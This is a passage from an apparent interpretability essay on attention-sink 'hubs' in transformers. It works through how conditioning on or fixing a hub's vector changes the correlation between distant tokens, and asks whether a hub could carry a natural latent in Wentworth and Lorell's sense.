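Let $H$ have a variance of 0.2 and the noise a variance of 0.8, with a correlation of $0.9^d$ between the noise at two tokens $d$ places apart. The two sources are independent, so

$$\text{corr}(X_i, X_j) = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^d, \qquad \text{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid H) = 0.9^d$$

| Distance | Total correlation | Correlation given $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
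| 50 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.00003 |

Without conditioning on $H$, the correlation between two tokens never falls below 0.20, so by that measure no two tokens are far apart. If all the variables are normally distributed, two distant tokens share 0.03 bits of information at any distance. A long block of distant tokens gives 0.16 bits about any one token, because averaging over the block cancels the noise and reveals $H$. Given $H$, the correlation decays as if there were no hub, and tokens fifty places apart are far apart.

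How well this works depends on how well one knows $H$. If the hub's vector accounts for only half the variance of $H$, the other half still links all the tokens, and the correlation levels off at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A hub that never varies, such as a fixed first token in a causal model, creates no correlation.

Conditioning on the hub doesn't remove all long-range dependence. If a retrieval head copies a name from page one to page nine, the two positions remain dependent even when the hub's state is known.

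### Hubs that collect

In the example, influence runs only from $H$ to the tokens. A hub in a vision transformer also takes in information from the patches, which makes it their common effect. Conditioning on a common effect creates dependence between its causes. For example, two dice are independent, but if you know that they add up to seven, you can work out one from the other.

Take $n$ independent tokens with the same distribution and let the hub be their mean $M$. Subtracting $M$ from each leaves $X_i - M$, and with a variance of $\sigma^2$ per token,

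$$\text{corr}(X_i - M,\; X_j - M) = \frac{-\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2(1-1/n)} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The induced correlation is −0.11 for ten tokens and −0.001 for a thousand, and it does not depend on distance. When a hub averages a whole text or image evenly, the induced correlation between any two tokens is too small to worry about.

Conditioning on a selective hub, however, can create the long-range links it was supposed to remove. Suppose the hub gives two tokens a weight of 0.3 each and 400 others a weight of 0.001 each. Given the hub's value, the correlation between these two tokens is −0.996, even if they are at opposite ends of the text and were unrelated before conditioning.

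This problem can be solved in the layered graph, where collecting and broadcasting use different edges. The hub's vector after layer $\ell$ is an effect of the other positions at earlier layers and a cause of them at later ones. Observing that vector blocks the routes through it, but also makes its causes dependent on each other, and the residual stream carries those causes forward to the later layers. Setting the vector to a fixed value blocks the same routes without creating this dependence, because the fixed value contains no information about the other tokens.

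Suppose again that the hub is the mean of $n$ independent tokens and sends it back to all of them, so that each becomes $X_i + M$. The correlation between two of the updated tokens is then:

| Treatment of the hub | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Observed and conditioned on | −0.11 | −0.001 |
| Set to a fixed value | 0 | 0 |

In a real model, the hub collects and broadcasts information many times, so one has to hold its vector fixed at every layer. Fixing it at its average over many inputs is better than setting it to zero, because the average keeps the sink in place, so the model is less likely to form a new one. To get a distance, one would then measure the dependence between pairs of positions, by correlation across inputs or by changing one and observing the other, and plot it against the number of positions between them.

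The second part of premise 5 is therefore false for identifiable hubs. Holding their vectors fixed removes any dependence that runs through them, and the distances between the remaining positions can still mean what they did. The first part looks doubtful too. Parodi and colleagues tried a version of this intervention by swapping registers. The patch representations changed very little in DINOv3 and moderately in DINOv2, with no loss on the tested tasks. A causal model needs even less care, because its first token takes in nothing from later tokens, so conditioning on it can't create dependence among them.

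### Could the hub be the abstraction?

Knowing the shared signal and treating the rest as local is close to what Wentworth means by an abstraction. His essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a spinning gear. The shared signal is the gear's speed, which one can work out from any small patch of metal. Given that speed, knowing how atoms rattle in one patch doesn't help predict how they rattle in a distant one.

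To define the global part, he imagines repeatedly erasing one variable at a time and drawing a new value from its distribution given all the others. Information that survives this indefinitely must exist in many places at once. He argues that this information accounts for all dependence at a distance, whichever series of nested blankets defines distance, which improves on the Telephone Theorem. He expects the proofs, which take infinite limits, to contain subtle errors. Like the Telephone Theorem, they assume local interactions, which full attention doesn't have.

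Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the idea without reference to distance. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over the observed variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda) \qquad\qquad \text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i$$

Mediation means that the observed variables are independent given $\Lambda$. Redundancy means that each variable alone determines $\Lambda$ with at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty ($H$ is entropy). The temperature of a gas is natural over well-separated chunks, because a thermometer in any chunk gives the same reading and the chunks have nothing else in common.

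Their main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. If there are two observed variables and each alone determines $\Lambda'$, they share that information, and the mediator must contain everything they share. So if one model contains a natural latent, any other model that makes the same predictions and explains how the same variables interact must also contain it in some form.

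The shared signal in the example above fails both conditions for single tokens. Neighbouring tokens stay correlated given the signal, and one token accounts for only 20% of the signal's variance. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping variables into chunks, which also tightens their error bounds. A block of 100 tokens accounts for about 60% of the signal's variance, and a block of 1,000 for about 93%. Two such blocks separated by 50 tokens are almost independent given the signal. The signal is therefore approximately natural over long, separated blocks.

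A broadcasting hub sends the same vector to every position that attends to it, so the transformer itself makes the hub's information redundant across those positions if their later vectors retain a readable copy. For example, a DINOv2 hub can reveal the model of an aircraft, but the patches of sky in the original photograph can't. This information is therefore not redundant over the image, and could be natural only over the patches' later vectors, after the broadcast. Mediation is also harder to satisfy, because full attention links distant patches directly and the hub would have to account for everything they share.

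A hub that sends the same vector for every input passes the redundancy test trivially, because a constant has no uncertainty. It passes the mediation test only if the observed variables were already independent, which leaves nothing to summarize. The image swaps suggest that much of what DINOv2's hubs send is the same for every image. The global pathway of Fesser and colleagues is a better candidate, since they built it to collect information from every token and send the result back.

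The hub may also reflect the architecture more than the data. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same circuit behind GPT-2's sink whether the input was prose, mathematics or code. Wu and colleagues' theorem holds whatever the tokens mean. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a gate on the attention output removes the need for a sink. The training data is the same with or without the gate, so if adding the gate removes a hub, that hub can't be a feature of the data.

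The hub's content could be such a feature even if its existence isn't. The same paper describes a rival interpretation, in which the model uses sinks to store information for later use. The theorem on natural latents suggests a test. One could train one model with hubs and another with gates until they predict equally well, then try to recover the varying part of the hub's vector from separate blocks of the gated model. If this fails, the hub probably didn't hold a natural latent. Success would be weaker evidence, since the two models might share plenty of information that isn't a natural latent, and a transformer's internal vectors need not satisfy mediation.
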